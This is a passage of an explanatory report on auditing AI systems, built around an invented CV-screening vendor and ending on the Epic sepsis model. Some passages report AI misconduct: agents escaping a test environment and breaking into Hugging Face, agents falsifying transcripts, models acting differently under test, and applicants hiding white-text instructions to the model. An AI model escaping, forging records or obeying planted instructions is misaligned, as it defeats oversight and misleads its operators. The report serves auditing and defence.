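The formula works only if every record has the same chance of selection, so the auditor should draw the sample from the full list instead of accepting 865 records the vendor picked. At least two recruiters should judge each record separately. If they often disagree, part of the "error rate" is a difference of opinion about who is suitable, and the auditor should report how often they disagreed.

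#### Why subgroups need their own samples

An overall error rate of 10% can hide a much higher rate in a small group. Suppose applicants over 55 make up 5% of the records and 19.5% of their labels are wrong, compared with 9.5% for everyone else. The overall rate is:

0.05 × 19.5% + 0.95 × 9.5% = 10%

A random sample of 865 would contain only about 43 applicants over 55. If eight of their labels were wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the group's error rate would run from about 10% to 33%. The auditor could not tell whether the contractor had mislabelled older applicants about as often as other applicants or three times as often.

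To estimate a group's error rate to within two points, the auditor needs roughly as many records from that group as it would take to estimate the rate for the whole dataset. At an error rate of 10%, the auditor needs 865 records for each group, or 3,460 for four groups. Estimating the 19.5% rate for older applicants would take about 1,500 records. The auditor must then weight each group by its real share when calculating the overall rate. A plain average of 19.5% and 9.5% would give 14.5%, which is far too high because it treats older applicants as half of the dataset.

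The auditor should also record which way the errors go. Random errors by the contractor will mostly make the model less accurate. But if the contractor usually erred by marking qualified older people "unsuitable", the model has learned to reject them, even if the error rate is the same.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare problems. If one record in 1,000 came from an employer that never permitted its use, a random sample of 865 records would have a 42% chance of containing none of them. To find them, the auditor should search the whole dataset by employer and compare the results with the contracts.

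### Leakage between training and test data

A developer normally sets aside some data to test a model on cases it has not seen. Leakage occurs when the test cases, or clues to their correct answers, get into the training data. The model can then do well on the test by remembering answers.

Suppose the vendor tests its model on 2,000 CVs, and 500 of them were also in the training data. The model gets 98% of those 500 right but only 76% of the other 1,500. The vendor would report:

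(490 + 1,140)/2,000 = 81.5%

If the employer's contract requires 80% accuracy, the model passes, although it is right about new applicants only 76% of the time.

Test data can end up in the training set without any dishonesty. People send nearly the same CV to several employers, so if the vendor splits its data at random by application, one copy may go into the training set and another into the test set. Splitting by applicant avoids this. Searching for identical files will miss a CV on which only the date has changed, so the auditor should also search for close matches in names, employers and long passages of text.

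Clues to the answer can also leak into the data. An application file may include an "interview date" field, which recruiters filled in only for people they had decided to invite. A model that learns to look for a date will do very well in the test but badly in use, because that field is blank in every new application. The auditor can look for fields that recruiters completed after making their decision, remove them and test again.

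Using the same test set repeatedly can inflate a system's measured accuracy. If the vendor tries 20 equally good versions on the same 2,000 CVs and keeps the one with the best result, luck alone could make that version appear almost two percentage points more accurate than it is. With only 200 CVs, the error could exceed five points. The auditor therefore needs a list of every version the vendor tried, including those it abandoned.

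The best protection is to test on CVs that arrived after training ended and that the vendor has never held. This is especially useful if the vendor built its product on another company's AI model, which may have been trained on test questions published on the web. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 major AI companies it scored adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests whose results they reported.

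### Checking the training run

If a model is fairly small, the auditor can ask the vendor to retrain it from the recorded code, data and settings while the auditor watches. The two models should give nearly the same scores, although hardware can introduce small differences. If the scores differ a lot, the records are incomplete or describe a different model.

The auditor also needs to check that the files in use are the ones in the records. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. If the vendor recorded the hash of the approved model on 9 May, the auditor can calculate the hash of the model on the server and compare the two. A match is strong evidence that nobody has altered the file since, but it doesn't show whether the approval was sensible.

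Retraining a large general-purpose model to check its training records would cost far too much. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that combines cryptography and AI, explains that proving how a model was trained is substantially harder than proving that it produced a given output, because training takes a long time, often involves random choices, and requires vastly more computation.

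Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, propose a cheaper check that shifts most of the work to the developer. During training, their software records a fingerprint of the data used in each step and of the model's settings before and after that step. Each entry is linked to the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. The software also reruns randomly chosen steps to check that they produce the recorded result. An outsider can then test whether a particular document was in the training data, which would be a direct way to detect leakage.

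Repeating randomly chosen steps catches extensive cheating more easily than a single false step. If the software repeats 1% of the steps, a developer who falsified 300 of them would have about a 5% chance of escaping the check, while one who falsified a single step would have a 99% chance. The fingerprints are also designed to make small hidden changes to the model difficult.

Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. On a model with about 2 billion, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The leading general-purpose models are much larger. The practical version of the method also assumes that a developer cannot tamper with the program that signs the records. The method has to run during training, so it cannot establish what went into a model that already exists.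 It also cannot show whether the recorded data was lawful to use or accurately labeled.

### Building on another company's model

Many vendors do not train a model from scratch. Suppose the CV-screening vendor took another company's general-purpose model and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the 200,000 applications. The auditor can examine those applications, but neither the auditor nor the vendor can see the enormous collection of text that the original model was trained on. An employer that builds its own screening tool on such a model has the same problem.

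Being able to download a model does not necessarily help an auditor examine its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI calls for. There are exceptions outside those 16, such as a Swiss public consortium, mentioned in Mozilla's introduction, that released its model's data and training code as well as the model.

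#### The EU's summary of training content

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that release a new general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of the content they trained it on. They have until August 2027 for older models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The summary is partly meant to help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its training data is, so the invented vendor is among the intended readers.

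A complete summary names the large public datasets the developer used. It describes the developer's web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) and when they collected data. It lists the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or the top 1,000 domains instead. The summary also covers data from the developer's users, text that other AI models generated, and steps to respect copyright and remove illegal material.

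To protect trade secrets, the European Commission limited what the summary must disclose. Developers do not have to list individual works or reveal the exact mix of sources, and they report the amount of data only as one of three very broad ranges. They can describe licensed data briefly, and need to name other private datasets only if these are publicly known. If the vendor's test CVs came from a small recruitment website outside the top 10% of domains, the summary would not reveal whether the model had been trained on them. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer rightsholders' questions about unlisted domains.

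The Commission's AI Office can check whether a developer has correctly completed the template for its training data summary, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This check does not cover whether particular content was in the training data, so auditors should treat the summary as the developer's own statement.

Blankvoort and colleagues, at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla, developed a way to grade the summaries. They divided the template into 242 small questions, such as whether a field was complete and whether its answer was clear. They weighted the answers by importance and combined them into one grade for transparency and another for usefulness. When they searched in January 2026, they found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but they did find four from other organisations and a similar document for Microsoft's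 Phi-4 model. That document answered a question about whether the model had learned from public data with the statement that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

More summaries appeared as the AI Office's power to enforce the rule took effect on 2 August 2026. The Trinity researchers' review that week, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), found that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without specifying which edition they had used, so a reader could not look up the pages. Some statements were too vague to use, such as one that a company "may" filter illegal content in a certain way.

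The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that by early December the group had found 80 summaries and judged that 46 models still lacked one. One summary from the small French developer Pleias got A+ for both transparency and usefulness, and the Swiss consortium's Apertus got A and A+. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got C and D+. These grades do not measure legal compliance, because the method also marks developers down for leaving optional fields blank.

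A similar California law, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary covering 12 categories. Orr found that OpenAI's disclosure lists broad types of source, such as publicly available internet data and licensed datasets, but copyright holders cannot tell from it whether their work is included. Orr also doubts that more detail would be enough, because a list of contents does not show why a company chose them. An auditor of the screening model might learn that the underlying model was trained on millions of English web pages, but not why its developer had filtered out certain pages or whom that affected.

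#### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues' index covers disclosure more widely. It scores companies on 100 questions about their leading general-purpose models, 20 of which concern how a company acquires and processes its data and what the data contains. These include questions about the five largest sources of licensed data and the instructions the company gave to people who wrote training examples.

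The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Changes to the questions and the list of companies may explain part of the fall, but some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did considerably better than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask more questions.

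The index measures whether a company discloses something, so a high score is not evidence that its data is good. A high score also does not guarantee that the company has published the EU summary. The AI Accountability Lab's preliminary list of models with missing summaries includes four from IBM, the index's top scorer. An auditor should look up the exact model that the vendor uses instead of relying on the developer's reputation.

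The vendor can reduce the problem. The AI Act requires developers to give technical documentation to companies that build on their models, and the vendor can ask for more in its contract, such as notice before the model changes. The vendor can also choose a model whose developer has published the data, if that model is good enough at the task. Otherwise the auditor can only record that nobody examined the original training data, and rely more on tests of the finished product.

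### From good records to good behaviour

A vendor might pass every check so far and still have a bad model. Its records might be accurate and complete, but if its labels came from recruiters who undervalued people with career breaks, the model would learn to undervalue them too.

Kim and colleagues accordingly treat evidence about process as an incomplete sign of a system's quality. Records could still be useful as an indication of quality, if vendors of good models are more likely to keep them. Suppose that half of all screening models are good, and that 70% of vendors with good models have complete records, compared with 40% of vendors with bad ones. The chance that a vendor with complete records has a good model is:

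0.7/(0.7 + 0.4) ≈ 64%

That is a modest improvement on 50%, and it might not last if buyers began to insist on complete records. Vendors with bad models would hire someone to write the records. If 95% of vendors with good models and 90% of those with bad ones then had complete records, the figure would fall to about 51%. Making documentation compulsory can therefore weaken it as a signal of quality, although the documents may still be useful in other ways.

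Stronger proof of what happened during training does not necessarily solve this problem. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) criticise cryptographic and statistical methods for verifying companies' claims when outsiders have limited access. To make a claim checkable by computer, researchers have to turn a complicated question about responsible development into a precise mathematical one. Paris and colleagues argue that existing methods introduce systematic errors in this translation. These errors create loopholes that dishonest companies could exploit, and people would trust verification more than it deserves.

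The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a way to prove, without revealing the model or the data, that a developer trained a decision tree (a simple type of model) under a fairness constraint. Suppose a vendor used this method with a constraint that compared only men and women. The proof could be valid even if the model rejected most qualified applicants over 55. An employer that read "mathematically proven to be fair" might skip the test that would have revealed the age bias.

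The criticism by Paris and colleagues is a good reason to ask exactly what a proof covers before relying on it. It is a weaker argument against ordinary records of data and training, which are not its main target. Paris and colleagues also want better technical and non-technical verification.

The best reason to keep process records is that they make faults traceable. Suppose several employers notice that version 4.2 gives low scores to people who took time off to care for children. The vendor could confirm the problem without records, but would have to guess at its source. Process records might show that the contractor was told in March to label any application with an unexplained employment gap "unsuitable", and that 12,000 applications were labelled in that batch. They would also show who approved the instructions, which other versions were trained on the same batch and which employers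 had used those versions.

The March batch would still be only a possible cause, because people with career breaks might have received low scores for another reason. To find out, the vendor could correct the 12,000 labels, retrain the model with everything else unchanged, and score the same CVs again. If the gap largely disappeared, the labels were probably the main cause. If it remained, the vendor would have to look for another cause, perhaps in the general-purpose model whose training data it cannot see.

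## Testing a system whose reasoning cannot be read

An auditor who cannot trace a model's score to its causes can still give the model applications and record the results. This is called behavioural testing. The auditor can use it to estimate precisely how often a fault occurs, but only in applications like the ones tested. Showing that a fault is rare takes more tests than most people expect.

### What a clean result proves

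Suppose the auditor of the invented CV-screening model is worried about a serious fault: the model misreads a file and gives a qualified applicant a score of zero. The auditor tests 3,000 applications and never sees this happen, but the fault could still exist. A fault that affected one application in 10,000 would have a 74% chance of not appearing in 3,000 tests.

The auditor can, however, work out how common the fault could be. Let *p* be the chance that an application triggers it. If the tests are independent, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

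(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound is 1 in 1,000. If the 40 employers together receive a million applications a year, the model could still wrongly give a zero to as many as 1,000 qualified people. The real number may be far lower, but 3,000 tests are too few to show that. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean tests.

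A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so 3,000 tests with one failure support a bound of only about 1 in 630. If the vendor then fixed the fault and reran the same 3,000 applications, a clean result would not support the 1 in 1,000 bound, because the vendor would already know which application to fix. The auditor would need to test the system on new applications.

The time needed for so many tests depends on how easily the auditor can recognise a failure. A program can detect a score of zero, but only an experienced recruiter can judge whether 41 is too low. At four minutes per application, 300,000 such judgements would take 20,000 hours.

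### When tests do not resemble real use

Suppose all 3,000 test CVs were typed documents, but 5% of real applicants send scans, and the model wrongly gives a zero to 10% of those. The real failure rate is then at least:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

That is 5,000 failures in a million, five times the auditor's upper bound, even though the arithmetic was correct. A random sample of 3,000 real applications would have contained about 150 scans and probably revealed the fault about 15 times.

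The tests may also not be independent. To save money, an auditor might take 100 CVs and make 30 versions of each by changing names and dates. If the fault depends on a file's layout, all 30 versions will pass or fail together. The 3,000 tests then give about as much information as 100 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%.

People also change their behaviour once they know about a system. Applicants might hide instructions to the model in white text on a white page, a trick that last year's applications would rarely contain. To find such weaknesses, an auditor has to try to break the system, as security testers do. Brundage and colleagues recommend such testing for AI because it can uncover combinations of small weaknesses that a checklist would miss. But it cannot produce a failure rate, since the tester chooses cases that are likely to fail. The results also depend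 on the tester's skill, so an auditor who reports that nobody managed to manipulate the scores should state who tried and for how long.

Some AI systems may also behave differently when someone is testing them, in which case even a large and realistic sample could mislead.

### Whether the test measures what the certificate names

Suppose a certificate describes the CV-screening model as "free of sex bias" because the auditor swapped the first names James and Jane on 3,000 CVs and no score changed. That is good evidence that the model ignores first names. But a CV can also reveal someone's sex by mentioning maternity leave or a girls' school, and the model might lower scores for either.

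The test therefore lacks construct validity, meaning it does not measure the quality named on the certificate. A more accurate statement would be "Changing applicants' first names did not change their scores." This sounds less impressive, but it would help a buyer see what else to ask about.

Many AI tests use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an answer key that lets people compare systems. Brundage and colleagues list poor quality, contamination by training data and weak construct validity among the problems with benchmark-based assessments. One example of poor quality is an answer key with errors. If 3% of the answers are wrong, a model that always gives the right answer will score 97%. A model that scores 99% must have repeated some of the errors, perhaps because it saw the answer key in training.

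Benchmarks also become less useful as products improve, because scores bunch together near the top. If three screening tools score 97%, 98% and 98% on the same 1,000 CVs, each score has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so the benchmark can no longer show which tool is best. Vendors also learn what kinds of CV a well-known benchmark contains and adjust their products to suit it, so their scores rise more than their products' performance for employers does.

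This is a problem for people who write standards, because a fixed public test makes results easy to compare but also stops being useful soonest. One solution is to standardise the method instead of the test, by specifying how to draw a sample of recent applications, how many recruiters must judge each one and how to calculate the result. Each auditor would then draw a new sample and keep it secret. Some samples would be harder than others, so auditors could add the same few hundred secret CVs to every sample and use them to adjust the scores for difficulty.

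Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company prefers. They recommend test environments that the company cannot monitor, since a company that sees the questions can prepare its next version for them.

An employer can run its own check by mixing 200 randomly chosen applications that the model rejected with 200 that it selected, and asking its recruiters to judge them without seeing the scores. If the recruiters rate the two groups about equally, the score is not measuring what the employer paid for, however well the model did on a benchmark.

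### What each kind of access adds

How much an auditor can test depends on what the vendor lets them see. Auditors often call their access "black-box" if they see only outputs, "grey-box" if they also see some internals, and "white-box" if they see all of them, although definitions vary. Documents and interviews add information that the model does not contain.

| Access | What it would allow in the CV-screening case | What the auditor could still miss |
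|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Score thousands of CVs, or change one detail and compare the scores | Faults that nobody thought to test for |
| Partial internals | See the probabilities behind a score, or switch off filters that correct odd results | How the model arrived at those probabilities |
| Full internals | Search the model for hidden behaviour, or alter parts of it and observe the effect | Whether customers receive the same model |
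| Documents and staff | Learn about past failures and abandoned versions, and find out which version is in use | Anything that staff hide or do not know |

An auditor who can see only a model's outputs still needs more access than an ordinary customer. Brundage and colleagues ask for generous usage limits and for versions of the model without safeguards. If a filter catches most of a model's mistakes, for example, the auditor must switch it off to learn how bad they are.

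Research on "unlearning", or training a model to forget hazardous information, shows what access to internals can add. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to forget knowledge about cyberattacks and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor who only asked such a model questions might conclude that the knowledge was gone. They also found that examining individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model, helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had introduced.

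Documents are a poor substitute for access to the model. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts how the evaluator METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, but could not question the main model involved. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either.

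The investigators therefore could not rerun the episode with one detail changed to find out what had caused it. METR also found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and it could not rule out better forgeries. An audit contract should require the vendor to keep a working copy of every version it has released, so that investigators can test it later.

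### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of a frontier AI company deserves. An auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high level does not mean that the company is safe.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
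| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs of several versions, and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial internals, safety documents and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals, and any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
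| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of hardware and sites at short notice, by several independent teams | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for anything outside the tests. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, which can reveal that the company published only the favourable ones, and checks that the tested model is the one customers use. At AAL-3, the auditor can follow major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 is for cases in which the auditor must assume that a well-funded company is trying to cheat, such as checking whether parties are keeping to an international agreement.

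In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues rated the best existing outside assessments AAL-1. One of the first was METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage's group expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

The assessors who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026 have some of the access that AAL-2 requires. But their assessments reach AAL-2 only if the assessors also repeat internal tests and confirm which model is in use. AAL-1 still best describes outside assessment in general, though a few assessors could now go beyond it.

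The levels are a proposal, not a standard, and the cost estimates are presented as very uncertain. An AAL-1 audit would also be too expensive for the invented vendor, taking a large share of its £4 million revenue. But auditors can follow the principle behind the levels in an audit of any size, by stating how sure they are and why. An employer would learn more from "we tested outputs for three weeks and relied on the vendor's description of its data" than from "we found no significant problems".

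### Explanations produced after the fact

If tests show that a model treats some applicants badly, the employer will want to know why. Many vendors offer software that produces an explanation for each score. For example, it might attribute points to different parts of a CV and report that a career gap lowered the score.

Such figures depend on the method as well as on the model. Suppose an applicant has a career gap and no licence, and the model scores the CV at 41. If the auditor removes the gap, the score rises to 55. Adding the licence instead also raises it to 55, and making both changes raises it to 60. The gap therefore lowers the score by 14 points if the applicant has no licence (55 − 41) but by only five if the applicant has one (60 − 55).

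A popular method averages these two figures to get a Shapley value, which here is 9.5 points. The missing licence also gets 9.5, so the two values add up to the 19 points the applicant lost. But 14, 5 and 9.5 are all correct answers to slightly different questions, so a vendor that wanted to play down the effect of career gaps could choose the method that gives the smallest figure.

Other software builds a simple model that imitates the complicated one and explains the simple model instead. If the two agree on 95% of 1,000 applicants, the other 50 receive reasons for a decision the real model did not make. These may well be the people with unusual careers, who most need an explanation.

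A product built on a language model can also explain its scores in ordinary sentences. These explanations are another output of the model, not a record of how it calculated the score, but the auditor can test them. If the model attributes a low score to a lack of management experience, the auditor can add some to the CV. If that raises the score by one point, but removing a career gap raises it by 15, the stated reason was at best incomplete. A standard could require vendors to report how often their explanations pass such a test.

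Written reasoning may be less informative in recent models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops.

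After-the-fact explanations still help an auditor decide what to test next. If many of them mention career gaps, the auditor has good reason to test the system on several hundred pairs of CVs that are identical except for a career gap.

### Interpretability research in December 2026

Interpretability researchers try to understand a model from its internals instead of its outputs. As a model processes a CV, it turns the words into long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can record but can't interpret just by looking at them. For years, the most ambitious aim was to break a model into understandable parts and describe how they work together. If that succeeded, an auditor could explain a score of 41 by tracing it to the parts that produced it.

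Leading teams have since turned to more limited aims. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Its team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting problems that a model's written reasoning does not show.

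*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the newer tools, which translates activations into text. It uses two language models trained together. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. A closer reconstruction means the description carried more information about the activations.

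The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so a description can sound plausible and be wrong. Still, the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. In one set of trials, AI agents had to find what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and agents with the tool did better than those without it. Anthropic also used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and checked the tool's findings by other methods.

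Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases monitors for models in use on such tools, but that the tools are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Methods that use a model's internals do not always beat simpler ones. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons they selected usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples.

Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding whole models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field gave up on individual neurons too soon. Many neurons in an early image model seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata attributes this apparent mixing to flaws in the model's design and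 to weak research tools. In a version with ordinary design improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata believes researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response by a pseudonymous writer, praises Goodfire's evidence but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs. Even if they do, an auditor would need more than a description of each neuron, because a score may depend on thousands of them. Knowing what each neuron responds to does not show how they combined to produce a score of 41.

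A standard therefore cannot yet require auditors to explain individual decisions from a model's internals. It could require them to search those internals where the stakes justify the cost, and to test what they find. If a neuron in the CV-screening model responds to mentions of parental leave, the auditor can add parental leave to 500 CVs and see whether the scores fall.

### What formal verification can prove

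Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a certain property for every possible input. With a proof of this kind, the rule of three no longer matters, because there are no untested cases. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, give the example of an AI system that recommends investments. Part of the property they would want to prove is:

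for every *x*: RiskAverse(*x*) → LowRisk(*f*(*x*))

Here *x* is a customer's answers and *f*(*x*) is the system's recommendation. The formula means that every customer who wants to avoid risk gets a low-risk portfolio. A program called a solver either proves the formula or finds a customer for whom it is false, which shows the developer what to fix. (Proof may do less for public trust, since telling people about it had almost no effect in a study of 520 participants by Tausch and colleagues.)

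#### Ordinary software

Formal verification is well established for ordinary software, but it has taken a lot of expert work. For example, seL4, the core of an operating system, has a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of code do exactly what their specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years.

AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. One result shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is a stronger guarantee than any number of clean tests, but it applies only to those programs and input sizes.

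In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain that a proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from certain definitions and assumptions, but not that those definitions match the real program or that the conclusion is what anyone wanted. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in expert review of specifications, but their examples are convincing.

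In one case, an AI tool had to translate into formal language the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 5 × 9 = 45. The tool added the assumption that *x* is a whole number, without flagging it. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows logically from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

A certificate could contain the same kind of empty truth. Suppose the CV-screening vendor proves that "no applicant with a recorded age above 55 receives a lower score because of it". If the system never records age, the statement is true even if the model infers applicants' ages from their graduation dates and gives older people lower scores. An auditor should therefore read the specification before the proof, and ask for an example of a real applicant the specification covers.

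In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification but points out that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things and that verified systems can still have bugs.

#### Neural networks

The same methods can prove some properties of neural networks, the type of model behind most modern AI. A common one is robustness, meaning that a small change to the input cannot cause a large change in the output. But the calculations grow quickly with the size of the network. In a common design, each neuron adds up its inputs and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, so a network with only 50 neurons has up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of on and off, or about a million billion. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but this does not stop the rapid growth.

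A cheaper method calculates the range of values that each neuron can produce, but it may fail to prove things that are true. Suppose two neurons, *a* and *b*, each pass on the same number, which lies between 0 and 1, and the score is:

50 + 10*a* − 10*b*

Since *a* and *b* are always equal, the score is always 50. A method that tracks their ranges separately does not use the fact that they are equal, so it shows only that the score lies between 40 and 60 and cannot prove that it never falls below 45. In a network with many layers, this imprecision can build up until the result is useless.

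Faster computers and better solvers will help with the size of the calculation, but people must still specify what to prove. "Replacing any name on this list with any other never changes the score" can be written as a formula, but "Qualified applicants get high scores" cannot, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a qualified applicant. An employer with such a definition could use it to choose applicants without the model.

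Formal verification may be most useful for the ordinary software around a model. The vendor could prove that its program compares every score with the right employer's cut-off and never loses an application. These proofs would leave the auditor more time to test the model itself.

### Choosing a model that people can read

Another solution is to avoid uninterpretable models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain uninterpretable ones. Rudin reasoned that an explanation that always matched a complicated model would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases.

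Rudin also argued that readable models can be as accurate as unreadable ones, contrary to common belief. One example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Rudin and colleagues built a model with only three if-then rules, based on age, sex and number of past offences, and it was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from a county in Florida. A readable model is not necessarily fair, and many people would object to a rule that mentions sex, but everyone can see the rule and argue about it.

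A readable version of the CV-screening tool might give 30 points for a required licence, five for each year of relevant experience up to eight years, and up to 30 for a skills test. The auditor could see that career gaps do not directly affect the score. A rejected applicant could see how many points they got for each item and challenge a mistake. The employer would notice if a rule made no sense for the job.

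The case is weaker for free text and images, where simple rules often do much worse. A CV is mostly free text, and "managed a team of six" can be worded in hundreds of ways. A sensible compromise would be to use a language model only to extract facts from the CV, such as whether the applicant has a licence, and to calculate the score with published rules. The language model would still be uninterpretable, but its errors would be much easier to find, because anyone can compare an extracted fact with the CV. Applicants could check the facts themselves before the employer sees the score.

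Applicants might also exaggerate their experience to fit published rules. They already exaggerate to fit what they guess recruiters want, and employers can ask for proof of a licence or a past job. Publishing the rules would at least give honest applicants the same information as those who pay for advice.

The auditor can measure whether the simpler model is good enough. Suppose both models judge the same 2,000 new applications, and the complicated one is right on 76% of them and the simple one on 74%. Only the complicated model is right on 140 applications, and only the simple one is right on 100. The 95% confidence interval for the difference of two percentage points is then about 0.5 to 3.5 points. An employer might accept that loss to be able to give every applicant a true reason, but a hospital choosing a model to detect cancer might not.

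Rudin suggested requiring organisations that introduce an uninterpretable model for important decisions to report how accurate an interpretable one would be. An employer can put the same requirement in its contract with the vendor. If the vendor never built an interpretable model for comparison, neither side knows how much accuracy, if any, the uninterpretable one adds.

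## Auditing deployment and keeping the result current

A model that passes every laboratory test can still fail at a particular employer, so an auditor also has to examine the system where people use it. Even then, the findings may soon be out of date because both the software and the applicants keep changing.

### One sepsis model in many hospitals

A model that American hospitals use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how much results can vary between workplaces. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the model in 2018. Early treatment can save lives, so the model scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

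Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that a University of Michigan team checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays in 2021 and got 0.63. At the team's threshold, the model would flag about 181 of every 1,000 patients. Only 22 of those would have sepsis, and the model would miss another 44 patients who had it.

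One reason may be that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so its predictions partly reflected their suspicions. Performance also varied by hospital. A later study of nine hospitals found AUROCs from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

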